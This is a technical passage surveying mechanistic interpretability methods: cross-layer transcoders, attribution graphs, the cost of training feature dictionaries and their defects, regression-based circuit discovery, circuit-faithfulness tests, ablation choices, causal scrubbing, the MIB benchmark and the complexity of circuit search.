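An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure, but takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. It can therefore replace the layer, using a few active features instead of thousands of neurons.

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained such transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small 18-layer research model. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the true MLP output, the features $a^\ell$ and the prediction $\hat y^\ell$ are

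$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The loss is

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|\,a^\ell_i\big)$$

where $W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ joins together all the decoder vectors of feature $i$. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty comes closer to counting the active features than to adding up their strengths.

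Cross-layer features make circuits shorter. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and per-layer transcoders, which are trained one layer at a time, represent each repetition with a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. However, this can hide real steps. The per-layer transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer transcoder did not. If the original model works that way, the shorter explanation gets the mechanism wrong.

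### Why influence between features becomes linear

MLP layers usually sit between two SAE features in different layers. The MLP neurons respond nonlinearly, so the effect of one feature on the other depends on everything else that is active. When transcoders replace the MLPs, an earlier feature can affect a later one only through the residual stream, the attention heads, and other transcoder features, which the graph shows as separate nodes.

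Two nonlinear steps remain. The softmax sets the attention pattern, and normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ameisen and colleagues freeze both at the values they had when the original model ran on the prompt. Each head then multiplies the vectors from earlier positions by fixed weights and a fixed matrix. All direct influence now consists of additions and multiplications by constants, so the input to a feature $t$, before its threshold, is a plain sum over the nodes $s$ that feed it:

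$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W^{\ell_s\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec},s}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W^{\ell_t}_{\mathrm{enc},t}$$

The second formula applies when $s$ is a feature. $J$ adds up every route from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell_t$ through the residual stream and the frozen heads. Suppose a feature at an early word has activation 3, and a head attends from the last word to that word with weight 0.5. If the head's matrix turns the feature's decoder vector into one whose dot product with the target's encoder vector is 0.8, this route adds 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 to the target's input.

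### Building an attribution graph

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The steps are:

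1. Run the model on the prompt and replace each MLP output with the transcoder's prediction, keeping the original attention patterns and normalisation.
2. Add an error node at each layer and position, equal to the true MLP output minus the prediction. The result, called the local replacement model, matches the original's output on this prompt exactly.
3. Make a node for each active feature, input token, error and likely output token, and give the edge from $s$ to $t$ the weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$. A single backward pass per target node gives all the edges into it.
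4. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
5. Label the remaining features and group those that play the same role.
6. Change the activations of a group in the original model, and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

Pruning has to take account of indirect influence. Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge weight with its absolute value and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, then $M^2$ gives the strength of all two-step paths, $M^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

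$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I-M)^{-1} - I$$

They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This leaves around one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. For a short prompt about an acronym, 55 nodes remained.

People group the features by hand. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, matters, so they form one group. Automatic clustering didn't cover the range of groupings the researchers needed.

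In the grouped graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to "say Austin" features. "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

The interventions support the two-step route. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't produce.

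These tests are weaker than they look in some respects. To change the output, the researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero had too little effect. Direct effects between features are also almost certain to appear, since the attention patterns stay frozen and the remaining path is linear. The indirect effects are the informative results, especially the changes in the model's output.

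Ameisen and colleagues ran broader checks on the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. They also made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is less reliable for long chains of effects than for short ones.

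Each graph also covers just one prompt. A natural way to generalise is to calculate the fixed part of the connection between two features, which is the dot product of the first feature's decoder vectors, added together, with the second's encoder vector. Unfortunately, millions of features share the residual stream, and many pairs that never activate together have large weights by accident. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply the fixed weight $V_{st}$ by how often and how strongly the features occur together:

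$$V^{\mathrm{adj}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

This makes more of the strong connections understandable, but it tends to miss inhibition, because a feature that reliably switches another off will rarely be active at the same time.

### Scale and cost

The largest published dictionaries for commercial models contain tens of millions of features.

| Model | Type of dictionary | Features | What it misses |
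|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | SAE on the middle layer | 34 million | up to 35% of variance |
| GPT-4 | SAE on a layer five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | loss rises to that of a model with 10% of the training compute |
| 18-layer research model | cross-layer transcoder | 10 million | 11.5% reconstruction error |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | cross-layer transcoder | 30 million | 21.7% reconstruction error |

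A cross-layer transcoder can have far more parameters than the model it explains, because each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model, on a billion tokens would take $3.8\times10^{20}$ operations, or roughly 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this implies around 63 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as Gemma 2 2B. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 3,844 H100 hours. A company could manage either amount of compute, but the second transcoder takes 18 times as long to train for a model with only 4.5 times as many parameters.

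Covering every layer of several models takes much more compute and storage. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released SAEs for all layers of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. It used more than 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Its successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, as well as cross-layer transcoders. It has over a trillion parameters in total and took about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as the first release. In December 2025, Google DeepMind believed it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

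Generating the model's activations during training, rather than following the standard procedure of saving them to disk first, avoids much of the storage. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of 256 SAEs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, did this, so a single Nvidia A100 processor was enough to train an SAE. However, the model has to regenerate the activations for each new dictionary size. For cross-layer transcoders, programs that skip inactive features could in principle cut the computation by a factor of up to half the number of layers, although Ameisen and colleagues hadn't implemented this.

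Once a dictionary exists, others can reuse it. The open library *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs for models that already have transcoders, and researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have collaborated on replications and extensions. After disappointing results on practical tasks, however, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, as its Gemma Scope 2 announcement mentions.

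### What the graphs leave out

Without error nodes, the replacement model often predicts a different token from the original. In the 18-layer model, the largest cross-layer transcoder matched the original's most likely token in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, because much of it is easy to predict. Error nodes make the outputs match by adding the part the transcoder misses as an unexplained constant.

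Sometimes the graph leaves the interesting part of the computation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written in scrambled letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, presumably because the transcoder had been trained on little text of that kind. The graph therefore could not show what had triggered the refusal.

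Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The few hours of human work that Anthropic reported were for short prompts, but modern models can write out thousands of words of reasoning. Explaining that reasoning token by token would take thousands of graphs, each with more earlier positions to trace.

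Freezing the attention patterns leaves another serious gap, because the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended there. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model chose it because it had followed "Aunt". Induction heads do this matching, and older methods based on heads can explain it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The study of Chinchilla explained more of the attention involved in multiple-choice questions by finding the content gatherer heads.

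An attention score depends on a query and a key together, so explaining it with features means considering pairs of features. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training sparse replacements for attention layers too.

Graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and switch off when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, a researcher needs to know what switched those features off. Comparing a known name with an unknown one can reveal this, but only if the researcher already suspects the mechanism.

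Mixture-of-experts models pose a problem similar to the one attention poses. A router chooses which MLP blocks process each token, so a transcoder trained on the layer's total output would have to imitate both the router and the blocks. If researchers froze the router's choices instead, the graph would not explain why the model used those blocks. The Gemma and Llama suites described above are all for dense models, which have no router.

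### Defects in the dictionaries

A larger dictionary can split one concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Individual features also became less general as the transcoder grew. Analysts therefore have to group features by hand, and it is hard to tell whether the model uses the same mechanism on two prompts, since each prompt may activate a different subset of that concept's features.

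Splitting can also make a general feature fail to activate on some of the cases it should cover, which researchers call absorption. If a dictionary has separate features for New York and Los Angeles, its "US cities" feature may stop responding to those two cities. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower when only the specific feature is active than when both are. Someone who relied on the general feature to detect mentions of US cities would then miss the most common ones. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activations on its own. This encourages the features in that part to stay general.

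Barez and colleagues also list instability across seeds. Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can learn different features just because they started from different random weights. Finding a feature in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, and the evidence would be stronger if the feature appeared again in a second training run.

A few extreme activations can distort the training and evaluation of SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested released SAEs on the same collection of Wikipedia text. For one layer of GPT-2, increasing the dictionary from about 32,000 to 128,000 features, with 32 active, reduced the unexplained variance only from about 18% to 15%. When the test included every activation, one of the Qwen Scope SAEs, made for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, was less accurate than always predicting the average activation would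 be. Its makers had filtered out unusually large activations but didn't specify the threshold, so other researchers can't be sure which activations the SAE is meant to handle.

The most direct challenge to the usual quality scores comes from applying them to models with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge which highlighted words activated the feature.

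In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions scored lower. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word received a new random vector every time it appeared.

A likely explanation is that language is already sparse, since any particular word is rare, and a random network preserves much of this structure. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, even in a network that computes nothing useful, so a high average score can't show that SAE features reflect learned computation. The features of trained models may still be meaningful. Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while in random models they stay tied to one or a few. Interventions such as the swap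 from Texas to California are better evidence than the score, because they test what a feature does in the trained model.

### Finding feature circuits by regression

Researchers can also look for connections between SAE features across a whole dataset, but the number of candidates is enormous. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features have more than a billion possible connections between them. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid testing them by intervention. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the features' activations on $M$ prompts and then predicts each later feature from the earlier ones. If $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ hold the activations at an earlier and a later layer, it solves

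$$\hat A_{ij} = \arg\min_{A}\; \|Z_j - A^{\top} Z_i\|_F^2 + \lambda\|A\|_1$$

The first term is the total squared prediction error, and the second adds up the absolute values of the coefficients. This second term, known as the lasso penalty, sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the rest become the edges of the circuit. The method needs one forward pass per prompt and no backward passes.

On 17 small transformers with known circuits, CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 edge errors, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG, the averaged-gradient method from the previous section, and 3.61 for plain EAP. It took 16 seconds per circuit, compared with 49 for EAP-IG and 34 for EAP. The speedup was larger on SAE features: in a test that removed gender information from a classifier of people's professions, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds on Gemma 2 9B, while a method based on patching took 908. However, CircuitLasso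 selected features from only one layer in this test, so the result doesn't show that it can trace a circuit through a model of that size.

Yin and colleagues traced circuits through several layers of GPT-2 small, using sentences from a grammar dataset. One circuit followed a feature for words ending in "-self" from layer 8 to layer 12. It also linked "-self" to a feature for hunger and thirst, but the researchers consider this link spurious and attribute it to the two appearing in the same sentences. Regression on recorded activations can't distinguish a feature that drives another from one that occurs alongside it, so the edges, like attribution patching scores, are best treated as candidates to test by intervention.

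### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition tries to avoid the substitute network altogether. It splits the model's weights $\theta$ into components that have the same shape as $\theta$ and add up to it:

$$\theta = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c$$

Training adjusts the components so that only a few matter on any one input and each is as simple as possible, for example with low-rank matrices. If the split works, a researcher can delete every component that doesn't matter for a prompt and the model's output will hardly change. The remaining components are the mechanism the model uses on that prompt.

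In parameter decomposition, the components add up to the real weights, so there is no reconstruction error of the kind that produces error nodes, and the method can cover attention as well as MLP layers. Storing the components is difficult at scale because a thousand full-size components of a 2-billion-parameter model would contain 2 trillion numbers, although low-rank components need far fewer. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues listed parameter decomposition among the alternatives that had shown initial success at small scale.

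## Testing whether a circuit describes the model

A search over heads or features produces only a candidate circuit. To test it, researchers ablate parts of the model outside the circuit, inside it, or both, and measure how performance changes. Circuits from a replacement model need this check even more, because errors in the replacement may have shaped them. The results depend heavily on the ablation method, and a circuit can score well while leaving out parts the model uses.

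### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues judged their GPT-2 circuit by three criteria, which many later studies have adopted in some form. Let $M$ be the set of all model parts, $C$ the circuit, and $F(S)$ the average performance, such as logit difference, when the parts in $S$ work normally and the rest are ablated. $M \setminus K$ means all parts except those in $K$.

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the model, so $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small.
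- **Completeness:** the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. For every subset $K$ of $C$, $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ is small, meaning that the circuit and the model suffer equally from the same damage.
- **Minimality:** the circuit has no irrelevant parts. For every part $v$ in $C$, there is some set $K$ of other parts for which $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ is large.

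Later studies usually rescale faithfulness, as Hanna and colleagues did, so that the whole model scores 1:

$$f(C)=\frac{F(C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)}$$

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures completeness with the same ratio, replacing $F(C)$ with $F(M\setminus C)$. The ratio should be 0 for a complete circuit, because nothing outside the circuit can do the task. This test needs only one more run per prompt, but it checks only one subset $K$ from Wang and colleagues' definition, the whole circuit.

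A faithfulness score above 1 is also a failure. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one circuit in a 70-million-parameter model scored 3.48 because it included the parts that favour the measured answer but left out others that suppress it.

The GPT-2 circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Its 26 heads came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit without the backup and negative name-mover heads and with fewer of the heads that detect repeats. It came within 0.1, so it was more faithful. But when they ablated random subsets or whole classes of heads, the naive circuit lost much more performance than the model did, while the 26-head circuit's performance stayed close to the model's.

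The 26-head circuit failed a harder test, in which Wang and colleagues built subsets one head at a time, choosing heads to make the circuit and the model differ as much as possible. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, and the naive circuit did about as badly. The worst subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the team had no explanation for them.

Every head passed the minimality test, but a head only had to change performance by 1% of the model's logit difference for some choice of $K$. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits. One for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test, but in two of the six, removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

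Many studies now look only for the smallest circuit that meets a faithfulness threshold. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, takes the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness, in models with up to 4 billion parameters.

### Cancelling parts and backup parts

Two small examples show how this kind of search can go wrong. In both, the model's score is the sum of the contributions from part A, part B and the rest of the model, which contributes 3. Ablating a part sets its contribution to zero. In the first example, A adds 5 and B subtracts 5. In the second, A adds 5 and B is a backup that adds 5 only when A is ablated.

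| Parts ablated | Score with a cancelling pair | Score with a main part and a backup |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 8 |
| A | −2 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 8 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 |

Because A and B cancel, a search for the smallest faithful circuit drops both, since the rest of the model scores 3 without them. A search that removes one part at a time, as ACDC does, keeps both, because removing either one changes the score by 5. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes a locally minimal circuit, which stops being faithful if any single part is removed, from a cardinally minimal one, which has the fewest parts of any faithful circuit.

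Wang and colleagues' criteria don't determine which of these circuits is right. The larger one is the whole model, so it is faithful and complete, and removing either A or B has a large effect. The smaller one is also faithful, and it passes the completeness test because that test only ablates parts inside the circuit and so never removes just one of A and B. If everything except A and B is ablated, the smaller circuit and the full model both score 0, because A and B still cancel in the full model.

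The small circuit can leave out the pair and still predict the score correctly as long as the two always cancel. But if B subtracted only 1 on some new kind of prompt, the model would score 7 and the small circuit would still predict 3. The name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small oppose each other similarly, but they don't cancel completely. Small circuits pruned from weight-sparse models, in which most weights are zero, can also be misleading.

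When B acts as a backup for A, the smallest faithful circuit contains only one of them. A search for this circuit may therefore choose B, which does nothing when the model runs normally. A search that removes one part at a time keeps whichever it tests last. A search that patches each part separately in the intact model measures no effect for either, so it discards both and the score falls to 3.

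Completeness detects a missing backup. If the circuit includes A but not B, ablating A lowers the circuit's score to 3 while the model stays at 8. Minimality allows the circuit to include both, since B matters once A is in $K$. So a "minimal" circuit can include a part that has no effect when removed on its own. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* warns that the formal versions of all three criteria can give counterintuitive results, even though their verbal descriptions seem reasonable.

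### Zero, mean or another prompt's value

The score also depends on what replaces an ablated activation. Suppose a part outside the circuit outputs 11 on the test prompt, 10 on average, and 9 on some other prompt. The rest of the model subtracts 7, so the model's score on the test prompt is 4.

| Replacement | Score | Share of the model's score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 100% |
| zero | −7 | −175% |
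| mean (10) | 3 | 75% |
| value from the other prompt (9) | 2 | 50% |

Zero ablation removes everything the part provides, including what is the same on every prompt. Mean ablation removes only what varies between prompts. Resample ablation, which uses the part's activation from another prompt, also keeps what is constant but brings in details from that prompt that may point to a wrong answer.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list five other choices researchers make, including whether to ablate components or edges and whether to ablate them at every token position. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

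They then retested the GPT-2 circuit. The original score of 87% came from mean ablation of whole heads, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and so did ablating at every position. Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. The median was well over 100% when they ablated edges at specific positions, the method that best matches the original hypothesis. If Wang and colleagues had used a method that gave scores above 100% or below 0%, they would have had less confidence in the circuit and might have chosen different edges.

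The result also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after dividing. If the model scores 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit scores 2 on both, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%, but averaging the two percentages gives 125%. Miller and colleagues also found that averaging the percentages gave a higher result for the GPT-2 circuit. Scores varied widely between prompts, and some reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the model's logit difference was close to zero on those prompts. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

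Different ablations can also make different circuits correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the fraction of "x" characters so far. One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The circuit doesn't need this edge under resampling, which replaces the positions with an identical copy, but does need it under zero ablation, which destroys them.

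Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the true circuit, but their search algorithms used resampling, so the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match and made all three algorithms work on edges, each algorithm recovered that circuit perfectly. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines which task is being studied. They recommend zero ablation to include the mechanism by which GPT-2 small predicts that a name should come next, and mean ablation to study only how it selects between the names.

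Makou and colleagues note a related problem that arises when a search selects edges but researchers test the circuit by its components. The components can then use connections that the search never identified, which can make the circuit look better than it is.

The wording of the test sentences also matters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to find circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges on several versions of the indirect-object task. Faithfulness ranged from −0.85 to 0.42. A circuit found on sentences with added filler scored 0.33 on plain two-person sentences, while the circuit found on the plain sentences themselves scored 0.07. Since many circuits failed even on the wording used to find them, these figures are stronger evidence against EAP at this circuit size than against the idea that a good circuit would work on other wordings.

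### Stricter tests and their cost

One simple control is to compare a circuit with random circuits of the same size. If the random circuits do as well, the candidate's score reflects only its size. This control takes a fixed number of extra runs, so it remains practical in large models. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits, uses it and also ablates the circuit to confirm that the behaviour collapses.

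*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) used such controls for a circuit that learns labels from examples in the prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right label, and random sets of about the same size did far worse. A circuit of 189 heads outperformed the intact model, with a margin of 0.89 against 0.55 on one type of label. The result depends on which heads are in the circuit, but 189 heads are a lot to explain, and exceeding the model's margin counts as an error when the circuit is judged by how closely it matches the model.

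Searching for the subset whose removal makes the circuit and the model differ most, as Wang and colleagues did, takes more computation. In a simple version of the search, each step tries removing each remaining part in turn, running both the circuit and the model each time. For a circuit of $n$ parts, continuing until no parts remain takes up to $n(n+1)$ runs per prompt. The larger circuit in the table is the 1,041-edge circuit that Edge Pruning found in CodeLlama-13B.

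| Test | Runs per prompt, 26 heads | Runs per prompt, 1,041 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1 | 1 |
| Step-by-step search for the worst subset | 702 | about 1.1 million |
| Every subset | 134 million | about $5\times10^{313}$ |

Each run of the larger model also takes about 100 times as much computation. Testing random subsets takes less computation but can miss rare failures. Wang and colleagues tested ten random subsets and found no problem in the circuit that failed the search.

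Researchers can also search for the prompts on which a circuit's predictions differ most from the model's, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They found that the GPT-2 name circuit and the Python documentation circuit both failed on ordinary examples of their own tasks. The search takes about one run of the circuit and one of the model per prompt, so the compute needed grows with the model's size and the number of prompts rather than with the number of subsets.

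None of these tests checks what information a part carries. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* does, by treating an explanation as a claim about which activations can be exchanged without changing the behaviour. Take a small model that decides whether brackets are balanced, one of the two cases Redwood Research studied, and suppose that someone claims a certain head only compares the number of opening and closing brackets. The test goes as follows:

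1. Write the explanation as a graph, stating which part of the model each node represents and what information it carries.
2. For the head in question, pick another input with the same difference between opening and closing brackets, and use the head's activation from that input.
3. Do the same for the parts that feed into it, using separately chosen inputs that match on whatever those parts supposedly carry. For parts that the explanation calls irrelevant, use any input.
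4. Compare the loss with the original model's.

If $L_{\mathrm{model}}$ is the original loss, $L_{\mathrm{scrub}}$ the loss after these exchanges, and $L_{\mathrm{rand}}$ the loss when the outputs are shuffled among the inputs, the share of loss recovered is

$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{rand}}-L_{\mathrm{scrub}}}{L_{\mathrm{rand}}-L_{\mathrm{model}}}$$

A low share means that some part carries information the explanation left out. A high share is less conclusive, because an explanation in which every detail of the input matters will always pass. No other input matches, so nothing changes.

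The full test treats every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, then go through the MLP or skip it, which gives $(13\times2)^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$, paths, even without counting token positions. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has about $10^{169}$. An explanation in terms of only a few large parts needs far fewer branches, but it also gives less information about the model.

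### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Since so many choices affect the score, comparing search methods requires fixing those choices in advance. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, does this with fixed prompts, fixed replacement prompts and a private test set. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark and the results of a competition based on it.

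Its circuit track has four tasks: identifying indirect objects, adding and subtracting two-digit numbers, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering school science questions from the easy and hard sets of the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and each is tested only on the tasks where it is at least 75% accurate.

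Each method submits circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$. The benchmark approximates two areas:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is high when circuits do the task well, and the circuit–model distance (CMD) is near 0 when they behave like the model. CMD is the better measure of an explanation because circuits can have a high CPR without behaving like the model. For example, EAP-IG reached a CPR of 3.20 on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2, so averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the model did.

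Methods based on attribution patching and on learned masks did best in the first results. Three teams submitted eight more methods to the competition. One method combined scores from three versions of attribution patching with scores from Edge Pruning. Another kept edges whose effect had a consistent sign across data samples, and chose among them using integer linear programming, an exact optimisation technique. The table shows CMD for some of the methods, where lower is better.

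| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Names, Llama | Multiple choice, Qwen | Multiple choice, Llama | Hard science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Combined scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | not run | 0.04 | not run | not run |
| Consistent edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | not run |

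The new methods brought small gains where earlier ones already worked well. The combined method got a CPR of 2.43 for names in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, but it was not tested on the two larger models. On multiple choice in Llama, selecting consistent edges did much worse than plain EAP. Another method, which scores whole paths through the model, got a CMD of 0.02 for names in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen. A method that works on GPT-2 may therefore fail on a model only a few times larger.

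A method can also have a low CMD without finding faithful circuits small enough for a person to have some chance of understanding them. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections account for only a hundredth of the area, so a method could be completely unfaithful at those sizes and add just 0.01 to its CMD.

In MIB's second track, methods look for where a model stores a given variable, such as the country a city is in. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons in the first results. The best method learned its directions using labels for the variable. One team in the competition made further progress with nonlinear versions.

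### More than one correct explanation

A benchmark can rank circuits, but there may be no single correct one. In a 2025 paper, researchers trained small multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions and listed every possible explanation of each network. They tried finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and also starting with an algorithm and looking for where the network carries it out.

Neither gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same network's outputs, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms matched the network under intervention, and the same algorithm could match different parts of it.

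Exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, is a simple example of how this happens. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods always give the same outputs, so only the intermediate values could distinguish them. A network with spare neurons may contain values that fit both descriptions.

The result comes from very small networks and depends on particular standards for what counts as an explanation. Stricter standards would rule out some of the alternatives. Searches in larger models also find more than one circuit, although the token-copying circuits that Makou and colleagues found were largely interchangeable. Any circuit that reliably passes the relevant tests may be enough to predict or change a model's output. Having several candidate circuits is a more serious problem for someone who wants to know which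 algorithm the model uses.

### How hard the search is in theory

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the computation needed to find circuits grows with the size of a multilayer perceptron. A typical problem is to decide, given a network and a size limit, whether some circuit within that limit gives the same output as the whole network. The local version requires the outputs to match on one input, and the global version requires them to match on all inputs.

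Many of these problems are NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most experts doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Many stay hard even when certain features of the network or circuit, such as depth, are small, and many cannot be approximated efficiently either.

Some weaker problems are easy. A quasi-minimal circuit needs at least one part whose removal breaks it, but its other parts can be unnecessary. Deleting all of a network's parts in order would eventually break it on a given input, so at some point a single deletion must turn a working circuit into a broken one. The parts left just before that deletion form a quasi-minimal circuit. Repeatedly halving the list of parts finds such a point in about 14 tests for 10,000 parts. The resulting circuit may still contain thousands of useless parts, so it may be much larger than the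 smallest one.

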